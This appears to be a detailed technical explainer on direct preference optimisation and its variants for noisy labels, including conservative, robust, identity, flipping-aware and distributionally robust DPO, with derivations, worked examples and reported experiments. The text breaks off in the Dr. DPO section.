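# Direct preference optimisation and its robust, self-play, token-level and reasoning variants

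## How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open at the time, and that most models people called "aligned" had only learned to imitate good answers.

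### Preference pairs and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Whole-answer probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −50.

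Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date, while the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. This data is appealing largely because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

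DPO also uses a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. Training should not move the new model too far from this reference. When the SFT model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that as the reference.

### The objective that DPO replaces

To learn from comparisons, RLHF first turns them into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers y_1 to y_2 depends only on the difference:

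P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each score plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic function σ. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

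RLHF fits a separate network, the reward model, to the pairs under this formula. It then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the model being trained. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model, weighted by the constant β. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same sampled answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Without the penalty, the model could drift to answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly because the model's output consists of discrete tokens, so the usual method is a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation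 (PPO), which samples fresh answers throughout training.

### From the objective to the loss

Suppose for a moment that the reward r is known. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the model's answers, the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average of

log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)]

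This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, except that the bracket does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), repairs that and shifts the objective only by a constant that π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best possible model is therefore

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

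The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β at 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

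r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term now stands alone, and it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses nothing but the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the margin, β times the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus β times the log-ratio of the rejected one:

m = β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

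The probability that a judge picks the chosen answer is σ(m). DPO replaces π_opt with the model being trained and maximises the probability of the observed choices. This gives a loss of **−log σ(m)** for each pair, averaged over the dataset.

The DPO loss requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be written as β times the log-ratio of a policy's probability to the reference model's, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The loss takes a few lines of code. Because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed once and stored, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half.

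### A worked pair

Take one preference pair with β = 0.1. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −60. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero at first. Here are two places where training might end:

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −50 | −48 | −60 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −60 | −78 | −90 |
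| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | +2 | −10 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −18 | −30 |
| Margin m | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss −log σ(m) | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The chosen answer becomes about 7 times as likely in outcome A and about 22,000 times less likely in outcome B. The margin in B is still 2 because the rejected answer fell further, so the loss is identical. Researchers call the fall of the chosen answer in cases like B likelihood displacement, and −log σ(m) does not penalise it.

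The pair also shows the effect of β. A margin of 2 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to shift by 2/β, which is 20 at β = 0.1, 4 at β = 0.5 and 0.4 at β = 5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its reference for the same preference.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss explains which pairs drive training. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin itself changes with the model's parameters only through the two log-probabilities, since the reference model is frozen. Multiplying the two gives

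gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

A step of gradient descent therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). In the notation of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), which uses the same margin, every pair begins at m = 0 with a weight of 1/2. In outcomes A and B the weight has dropped to 0.12. If training had moved the pair the wrong way, to m = −2, the weight would be 0.88. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly thus have the most influence on training, and a pair's influence shrinks as the model learns it. A ranking is wrong when the rejected answer has the higher implied reward, which is β times the log-ratio and so measures change since the start of training.

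(The appendix of the 2023 paper swaps the two log-ratios in its derivation of the gradient, which would give the most weight to pairs already learned. The formula in the main text is the correct one.)

Training without this weight can make the model degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated one word over and over.

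### How far the equivalence with RLHF goes

The margin measures change from the reference model, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the model favours the chosen answer. Suppose the worked pair's reference log-probabilities were reversed, so that the chosen answer started at −60 and the rejected one at −50, and training moved them to −58 and −52. The margin would be 0.4 and the loss would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.513, but the rejected answer would still be far more probable.

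Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to object, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that DPO matches RLHF only under a condition on the reference model. If that model gives the chosen answer a lower log-probability than the rejected one, the gap must be smaller than the true reward difference divided by β, so smaller than 10 when the reward difference is 1 and β is 0.1. This seems to prove less against DPO than they suggest, because the algebra above never uses the condition and, as they acknowledge, where it fails the best model under the RLHF objective also ranks the rejected answer first. Their practical point is stronger, since training can stall before the model ranks the chosen answer first. If the reference model puts the chosen answer 30 behind and β is still 0.1, the order reverses only once m passes 3, when the gradient weight is below 0.05, a tenth of its starting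 value.

A more damaging objection is that the closed form assumes a model that can represent any distribution over answers, which a network with a finite number of parameters cannot do. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small case in which this alone does harm. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, which makes the second answer less likely even though it is the best of the three. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data and correctly generated labels. Under the RLHF objective, they note, the average reward can never fall below its starting point. The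 example shows that DPO can fail this way, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real networks, which have billions of parameters.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. They sampled 4 continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all 6 possible pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair. Because the task defined the classifier's score as the true reward, they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gained the most reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both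 methods pursue the same objective, so this suggests that DPO optimises it better.

The summarisation experiments used Reddit posts with human preferences from earlier work, and started from a fine-tuned GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's in 54%, and agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other (67% against 65%). On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

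The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 compared the models' replies with the chosen replies in the test data. DPO improved on the chosen replies and did as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling, a compute-heavy method that draws 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The test had no working PPO baseline, because the public PPO model tested did no better than the base model with any prompt or temperature. Best-of-128 served as a rough stand-in for PPO, so the claim that DPO matches RLHF in dialogue rested on that substitution.

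Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used the same dialogue data with Llama-2-7B and a PPO set-up tuned with much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. On competitive programming problems, their DPO model wrote no correct programs. With the same data and base models for both methods, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports PPO ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. DPO's 2023 lead over PPO was therefore partly due to weak PPO runs. DPO still spread because it was simple and worked well enough. According to Lambert, it took until the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted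 a wave of work on DPO.

### What the standard loss assumes

Much of that work changes the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the variants by criteria that include data quality, the kind of feedback, the size of the unit the loss applies to, and whether training is offline (on a fixed set of answers) or online (on answers sampled from the model as it changes). The variants change the standard loss in four main places.

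Standard DPO assumes that the labels are correct. The Bradley–Terry model allows for unexpected preferences, but they become rarer as the gap in quality grows, whereas a careless click can swap the labels on any pair, even an obvious one. If the labels in outcome A were swapped, the margin would be −2, the loss 2.127 and the gradient weight 0.88, more than 7 times the weight with the correct labels. Because DPO concentrates training on pairs the model misranks, it also concentrates training on mislabelled pairs. The loss also keeps falling slightly as the margin grows, while IPO, an early alternative, uses a squared loss with its minimum at a fixed margin.

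It also assumes that one score per answer can capture all the preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people violate this assumption in at least two ways. Their preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) when a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators also differ in ways that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal. When a circle is perfectly balanced, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and the model learns nothing from these comparisons.

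Because DPO trains on a fixed dataset, it can also favour answers outside that data. In an example from Xu and colleagues, there are three possible answers, the reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two, and the only pair in the data marks the first as better. A model that gives the first answer 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% reaches the minimum of the DPO loss, although the third answer is not in the data and the reference model would never produce it. PPO would incur the KL penalty as soon as it sampled that answer. Raheja and Pochhi note that in DPO the penalty holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the model during training.

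Finally, the loss treats each answer as a single unit, because it depends only on the answer's log-probability summed over all its tokens. In outcome A the rejected answer lost 18 points of log-probability, and the loss would be the same whether one token accounted for the whole drop or a hundred tokens each accounted for a little of it. The gradient also applies the same factor, β · σ(−m), to every token. If a rejected solution to a mathematics problem has twelve steps and only the ninth is wrong, training pushes down the eight correct steps before it with the same weight as the mistake.

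## Conservative and robust DPO: correcting for randomly flipped labels

Standard DPO gives extra weight to mislabelled pairs, and a preference dataset does not show which pairs are mislabelled. One response is to leave the errors unidentified and change the loss so that they cancel out or do less damage, which requires an assumption about how they arise.

### The random-flip model

The simplest assumption is that every pair starts with the correct label and that the two answers then swap places with probability ε, independently of the other pairs and of what the answers contain. ε must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take this model from earlier work on classification. Their theory treats ε as known, but in practice they choose it by trying several values.

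If a judge truly prefers an answer with probability p, its label favours that answer with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the better answer is labelled as preferred with probability 0.74. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) proves that standard DPO, given unlimited data, learns this diluted probability instead of the true one, so its margin drops from 2.20 to 1.05. The model still favours the better answer, because the diluted probability stays above one half whenever p does.

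Flipped labels cause a second problem when data is limited. A pair usually appears in the dataset only once, and a large network can memorise its label even if it is wrong. Dilution makes margins too small, while memorisation makes some of them large in the wrong direction, so a loss that enlarges margins corrects the first problem but worsens the second. Of the two best-known corrections, robust DPO enlarges margins and conservative DPO limits them.

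### How many labels are wrong

Liang and colleagues report that recent studies observed 20–40% noise in preference labels, whether people or language models did the labelling. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives 25–30% for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, citing 2024 work on reward models by Wang and colleagues. An audit can score both answers in each pair with a reward model and count the pairs in which the rejected answer scores higher. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) treats this as a sign of a possible mislabel, but the count also includes pairs that the reward model scores wrongly.

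Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) used a different method on the same data in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They placed similar labelled pairs in a model's prompt, one at a time, and measured how much each changed the probability the model gave to the human label. An AI judge considered 31.5% of the most anomalous test pairs mislabelled, compared with 18.4% of a random sample. AI judges agreed with each other on only 60–68% of pairs, so both figures are uncertain.

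Song and colleagues also tracked the suspect training pairs during a DPO run. After 100 steps, 56.7% of the pairs with confirmed errors opposed the model's overall update, compared with 37.0% of clean pairs. The model ranked the answers as labelled in 41% of the confirmed errors and 71% of clean pairs, so in that run it had not simply memorised the wrong labels. When they repaired or removed the flagged pairs and trained again, preference accuracy rose by only 0.5–0.6 points overall.

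Real labelling errors also don't appear to be random and independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked whether annotators judged similar prompts consistently. The median annotator contradicted themselves more than half the time in the PRISM dataset and about a third of the time in PluriHarms. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the errors were biased in particular directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that labels drift as the annotator's state changes during a session.

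### IPO and near-certain preferences

Even correct labels can cause problems when they are unanimous. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider two answers where judges always prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the second answer zero probability for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect.

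Small samples can make preferences look unanimous even where opinion is divided. If 80% of judges would prefer the first answer but the dataset contains only one judgement, the observed preference is 100% one way or the other. DPO can always lower its loss on such a pair by widening the margin between the two answers. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because its reward model never fits the data well enough to output infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the margin in this way, although stopping training early can help.

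Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the unbounded reward with a value between 0 and 1, the probability that a judge prefers an answer to a random one from the model that generated the data. Let D be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that m = βD. Under the new objective, the best D is the difference between the two answers' preference probabilities divided by β, so it is at most 1/β.

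Azar and colleagues show that individual labels are enough to train towards this optimum. Each pair enters the loss in both orders. With the chosen answer first, the label is 1 and the target for D is 1/β. With the rejected answer first, the difference is −D, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The two squared errors add up to

(D − 1/β)² + D²

which is lowest at D = 1/(2β). Rescaling and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss, **(m − 1/2)²**.

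In the worked pair, where β = 0.1, IPO would aim to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities by 5. Outcome A widened it by 20, so IPO would narrow it. At β = 0.5 the target would be 1, so β still affects the target however certain the labels look.

The IPO loss protects against overconfidence but not against wrong labels. Its slope is 2(m − 1/2), which has a size of 1 at the start of training, when m = 0, and 5 at m = −2. If the model learns to rank a mislabelled pair correctly and m falls to −2, the slope for that pair is therefore five times as large as it was at the start. Under DPO, the pair's weight would rise only from 0.5 to 0.88.

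### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It mixes the loss on the observed label with the loss on the swapped one, in proportion to how likely each is to be right:

L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Label smoothing, long used in classifiers, is the same technique: it replaces a target of 100% with, say, 80%. If a label is flipped with probability ε, the exact loss is −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. cDPO moves the mixture outside the logarithm, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss by Jensen's inequality.

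Because −log σ(−m) equals −log σ(m) + m, the formula simplifies to

L_cDPO = −log σ(m) + εm

The added term adds ε to the loss for each unit of margin. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives m = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.2 this is log 4, or about 1.39.

This limits memorisation but does not correct dilution. Suppose the dataset contained many noisy labels for a pair whose better answer is obvious. At ε = 0.2, 80% of the labels would be correct, so standard DPO would already settle at a margin of log 4. cDPO applies the same discount again, which gives the swapped answer a total weight of 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.32 and lowers the margin to log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75.

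### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that would on average equal the one DPO would compute from clean labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the swapped term and rescales the result. Write L⁺ for the DPO loss on a pair with its correct label, −log σ(m), and L⁻ for the loss with the label swapped, −log σ(−m). If the observed label is correct, the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)L⁺ − εL⁻] / (1 − 2ε)

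If the label has been flipped, L⁺ and L⁻ trade places. The first case has probability 1 − ε and the second has probability ε, so the average is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L⁺ − εL⁻] + ε[(1 − ε)L⁻ − εL⁺]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two L⁻ terms cancel. The coefficients of L⁺ add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L⁺. The rDPO loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean DPO loss for any ε below one half.

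In outcome A, L⁺ is 0.127 and L⁻ is 2.127. With ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.540 when the label is correct and 2.794 when it is flipped. Weighted 80 to 20, these average 0.127, which equals L⁺, consistent with the proof.

### Opposite corrections to the gradient

The rDPO loss also simplifies, to −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε) for the observed label. Where cDPO charges for margin, rDPO pays for it. The gradient has the same form for both as in standard DPO, so only the weight changes:

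| | Loss | Gradient weight | Weight at m = 2, ε = 0.2 | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | σ(−m) | 0.12 | None: the loss approaches 0 |
| cDPO | −log σ(m) + εm | σ(−m) − ε | −0.08 | log((1 − ε)/ε) |
| rDPO | −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε) | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.45 | None: the loss falls without limit |

At m = 2 the cDPO weight is negative, so a training step lowers the margin towards log 4. Under rDPO, a step on the same pair still raises the margin, with a weight almost as large as at the start of standard DPO training. At this flip rate the rDPO weight never falls below 0.33, however large the margin becomes.

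Mislabelled pairs get the same extra push, but in the wrong direction. If the label in outcome A were flipped, its weight would be 1.21, compared with 0.88 under standard DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, and the average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the weight DPO would give with clean labels.

The cancellation needs several noisy labels on the same or similar pairs. If a pair has only one label and no similar pair has an opposing label, its rDPO loss has no lower bound. As m grows, −log σ(m) approaches zero while −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling, by a third of a point per unit of margin at ε = 0.2 and by 2 points at ε = 0.4. A network that can fit each pair separately can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. The standard deviation of the estimate also grows with the margin. It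 is √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m| / (1 − 2ε), or 1.33 in the worked example.

Chowdhury and colleagues rule out this failure by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded. Their error bound then depends on a constant γ, the slope of σ at the largest margin the assumption allows. The slope is 1/4 at a margin of 0 and about 1/150 at a margin of 5. Since the number of samples required grows with 1/γ², allowing margins of 5 requires about 1,400 times as many samples as keeping them near zero. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the boundedness assumption, which ordinary training does not enforce.

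Choosing ε too high is also riskier than choosing it too low. If the true flip rate is 10% but the loss uses 20%, the average loss for a pair with an obvious better answer becomes −log σ(m) − 0.17m. This falls without limit as the margin m grows, even with infinitely many labels. If the true rate is 20% but the loss uses 10%, the average becomes −log σ(m) + 0.125m, which acts like mild label smoothing and has its minimum at a margin of about 1.95.

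### The cost in data

Even with a perfect correction, noisy labels increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. If labels count as +1 and −1, flips multiply their expected average by 1 − 2ε. The random error in an average of n labels falls as 1/√n, so restoring the original relative precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

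The proof covers models in which only the last layer is trained, and it assumes that the SFT model's answers cover the relevant features well. For full neural networks, the bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

### Tests of rDPO

The main experiment repeats the film-review task from the original DPO paper, again with GPT-2-large. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped each label with a probability of 0.4. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's continuations had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Standard DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Standard DPO's reward was also erratic, at 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400.

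They applied the same correction to the reward model in RLHF. With 40% of the labels flipped, PPO reached 0.78 with a standard reward model, 0.87 with a label-smoothed one and 0.94 with the corrected one.

The set-up suits rDPO because the flips are independent, the loss uses their exact rate, and the reward filter leaves pairs with a clear winner. Training is also short. The 1,000 batches of 16 pairs amount to 1.6 passes through the data, so the model has little opportunity to memorise individual labels.

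The test on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data is closer to practice because nobody knows the data's true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used it for cDPO too. They compared each model's replies with the chosen replies in the test data. Llama-2-13B-chat judged the smaller model's replies, and GPT-4 judged the larger model's. The figures below are improvements in win rate over the SFT model.

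| | GPT-2-large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

rDPO's lead over DPO is modest, and the comparison with cDPO is not quite fair, since they selected ε by rDPO's results alone. The best value of 0.1 is also well below the 18–30% that audits report for this dataset. The audits may count close calls as errors, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. The danger of setting ε too high would point the same way. Either explanation means that a practitioner cannot simply take ε from an audit.

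### Flips that depend on the pair

People presumably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers than on short, clear ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair in a method they call flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). It uses the exact loss that cDPO only bounds, with a separate rate ε_x for each pair:

L_FA-DPO = −log[(1 − ε_x)σ(m) + ε_x σ(−m)]

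A small logistic regression estimates ε_x from the answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between this estimator and the language model.

The gradient weight is DPO's σ(−m) multiplied by (1 − 2ε_x)σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε_x)σ(m) + ε_x]. At ε_x = 0.2, a pair at m = −2 has a weight of 0.23, about a quarter of what DPO gives it. If ε_x is 0.5, the pair has no influence. Above 0.5, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite of the label. The loss on a pair with ε_x = 0.2 cannot exceed −log 0.2, or 1.61, so no single wrong label can dominate the loss.

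Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in a way that depended on the pair, then measuring preference accuracy on clean test data. HH Golden is a variant of Anthropic's data with a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers.

| Preference accuracy (%) | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 20% / 40% flips | Pythia-1B, HH Golden, 20% / 40% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 20% / 40% flips |
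|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 / 51.9 | 83.5 / 58.6 | 73.9 / 65.0 |
| cDPO | 59.0 / 53.9 | 82.5 / 60.9 | 75.2 / 65.7 |
| rDPO | 61.7 / 47.7 | 87.8 / 56.8 | 74.0 / 64.0 |
| FA-DPO | 69.8 / 70.8 | 98.1 / 98.8 | 78.8 / 78.9 |

With 20% flips, rDPO matches or beats DPO on all three. With 40%, it falls below DPO on all three and leads by only a point on Mistral-7B, the fourth set-up tested. This contrasts with the film-review result, where the flip rate was also 40%. When flips concentrate on certain kinds of pair, most labels of that kind can be wrong even though the overall rate is below half. A single ε cannot correct for this, and rDPO's extra push then reinforces the wrong preferences.

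FA-DPO's results are probably too favourable. Xu and colleagues used a logistic model to estimate flip probabilities and flipped the pairs above 0.8, which made the errors highly predictable. FA-DPO's accuracy barely changes between 20% and 40% flips, as one would expect if it can identify the wrong labels almost directly. Xu and colleagues did make estimation harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but the flips correlated strongly with length (0.95 with the average length of the two answers).

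Preferences and labelling errors cannot be distinguished from the labels alone, because replacing ε_x with 1 − ε_x and σ(m) with σ(−m) leaves the FA-DPO loss unchanged. If long answers keep losing, for example, annotators may dislike them, or may prefer them but mislabel them. FA-DPO resolves this with a warm-up in which the model's early judgements guide the estimator, so it depends on those judgements being mostly right. On HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

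Repeated labels offer firmer evidence about errors. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO treats a 3–2 vote among annotators the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates how often each annotator is right, infers the most likely true label for each pair, and weights each pair in the loss between one half and one, with more weight for pairs with more agreement. It needs several annotators per pair and a record of who gave which label. Other methods need no estimate of the flip rate, and some also address deliberate tampering with labels.

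### When noisy labels do little harm

Im and Li study when standard losses work without correcting for flipped labels. They model the internal representations of prompts as two clusters, one for prompts where the first of two replies is right and one for prompts where the second is. They analyse DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC after a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are tight and far apart and the dataset is large, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate ε approaches one half. If the clusters are diffuse, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the analysis of rDPO, which does correct for flips.

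They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's evaluation sets and flipping up to half the labels. On prompts about willingness to make acausal trades, where the two groups' average representations were 18.3 apart, accuracy declined only at high flip rates. On prompts about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the distance was 5.1, it declined at much lower ones. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups further and tolerated more noise, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them least and tolerated the least noise.

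Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and choosing a noise-robust loss only if the separation is small. The check takes little compute, but their evidence comes from prompts with two fixed replies, which makes preference training resemble ordinary classification, whereas free-form answers vary far more. They also did not run cDPO or rDPO on the poorly separated data, where their theory predicts that a correction would matter most.

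## Dr. DPO: reweighting pairs when the error rate is unknown

Both cDPO and rDPO need a flip rate, and nobody knows the true rate for real data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying DPO"), which does not need one. It weights each pair according to how well the model currently fits it. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a general way of training models on data that may be unrepresentative.

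### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a dataset, which makes sense if the dataset resembles what the model will meet later. DRO drops that assumption. It considers every distribution Q within a distance η of the dataset Q₀ and minimises the loss under the least favourable one:

min over models of max over Q of E_Q[loss], subject to D(Q, Q₀) ≤ η

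The inner maximum reweights the training examples to make the model's average loss as high as possible. If D is the KL divergence, this multiplies each example's weight by e^(loss/λ) and then rescales the weights, with a smaller λ for a larger η. Examples that the model handles badly therefore gain weight. This helps when a dataset contains too few examples of a kind that will matter later, but it does not help with wrong labels, because a mislabelled pair usually has a high loss and would gain weight too.

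### Poor answers and wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise means poor answers, such as film reviews full of meaningless chatter, and pairwise noise means wrong rankings, where the worse of two answers is labelled "chosen".

The Dr. DPO paper argues that DPO already copes with pointwise noise, meaning poor answers in the supervised fine-tuning data. These answers produce a poor reference model, but the RLHF objective lets the trained model move away from it. If the KL penalty is replaced by a hard limit η on that movement, the matching value of β is approximately √(Var(r)/(2η)), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's answers. Doubling η therefore divides β by about 1.4. A worse reference model calls for a larger η, and so a smaller β.

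To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews written by the untuned model, then ran DPO on unchanged preference pairs. When the fine-tuning data contained only poor reviews, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, they replaced some of the chosen answers used for fine-tuning with rejected ones, and the best β fell as the share of rejected answers rose.

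When 40% of the preference labels in the film-review task were swapped, lowering β never brought DPO back to the reward it reached with clean labels.

### The loss and its pair weights

Dr. DPO addresses wrong rankings by replacing the average loss with

**L = −β' log E[exp(log σ(m)/β')]**

The expectation E is an average over the pairs in a training batch, and β' is a new constant, separate from β. Since exp(log σ(m)/β') is just σ(m) raised to the power 1/β', differentiating the loss gives each pair the weight

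w = σ(m)^(1/β') / E[σ(m)^(1/β')]

This weight multiplies DPO's own gradient weight, σ(−m). The weights average 1 over the batch, and pairs that the model already ranks as labelled get larger weights. As β' grows, all weights approach 1 and the method approaches standard DPO. It also reduces to standard DPO when a batch holds only one pair, because that pair's weight is 1.

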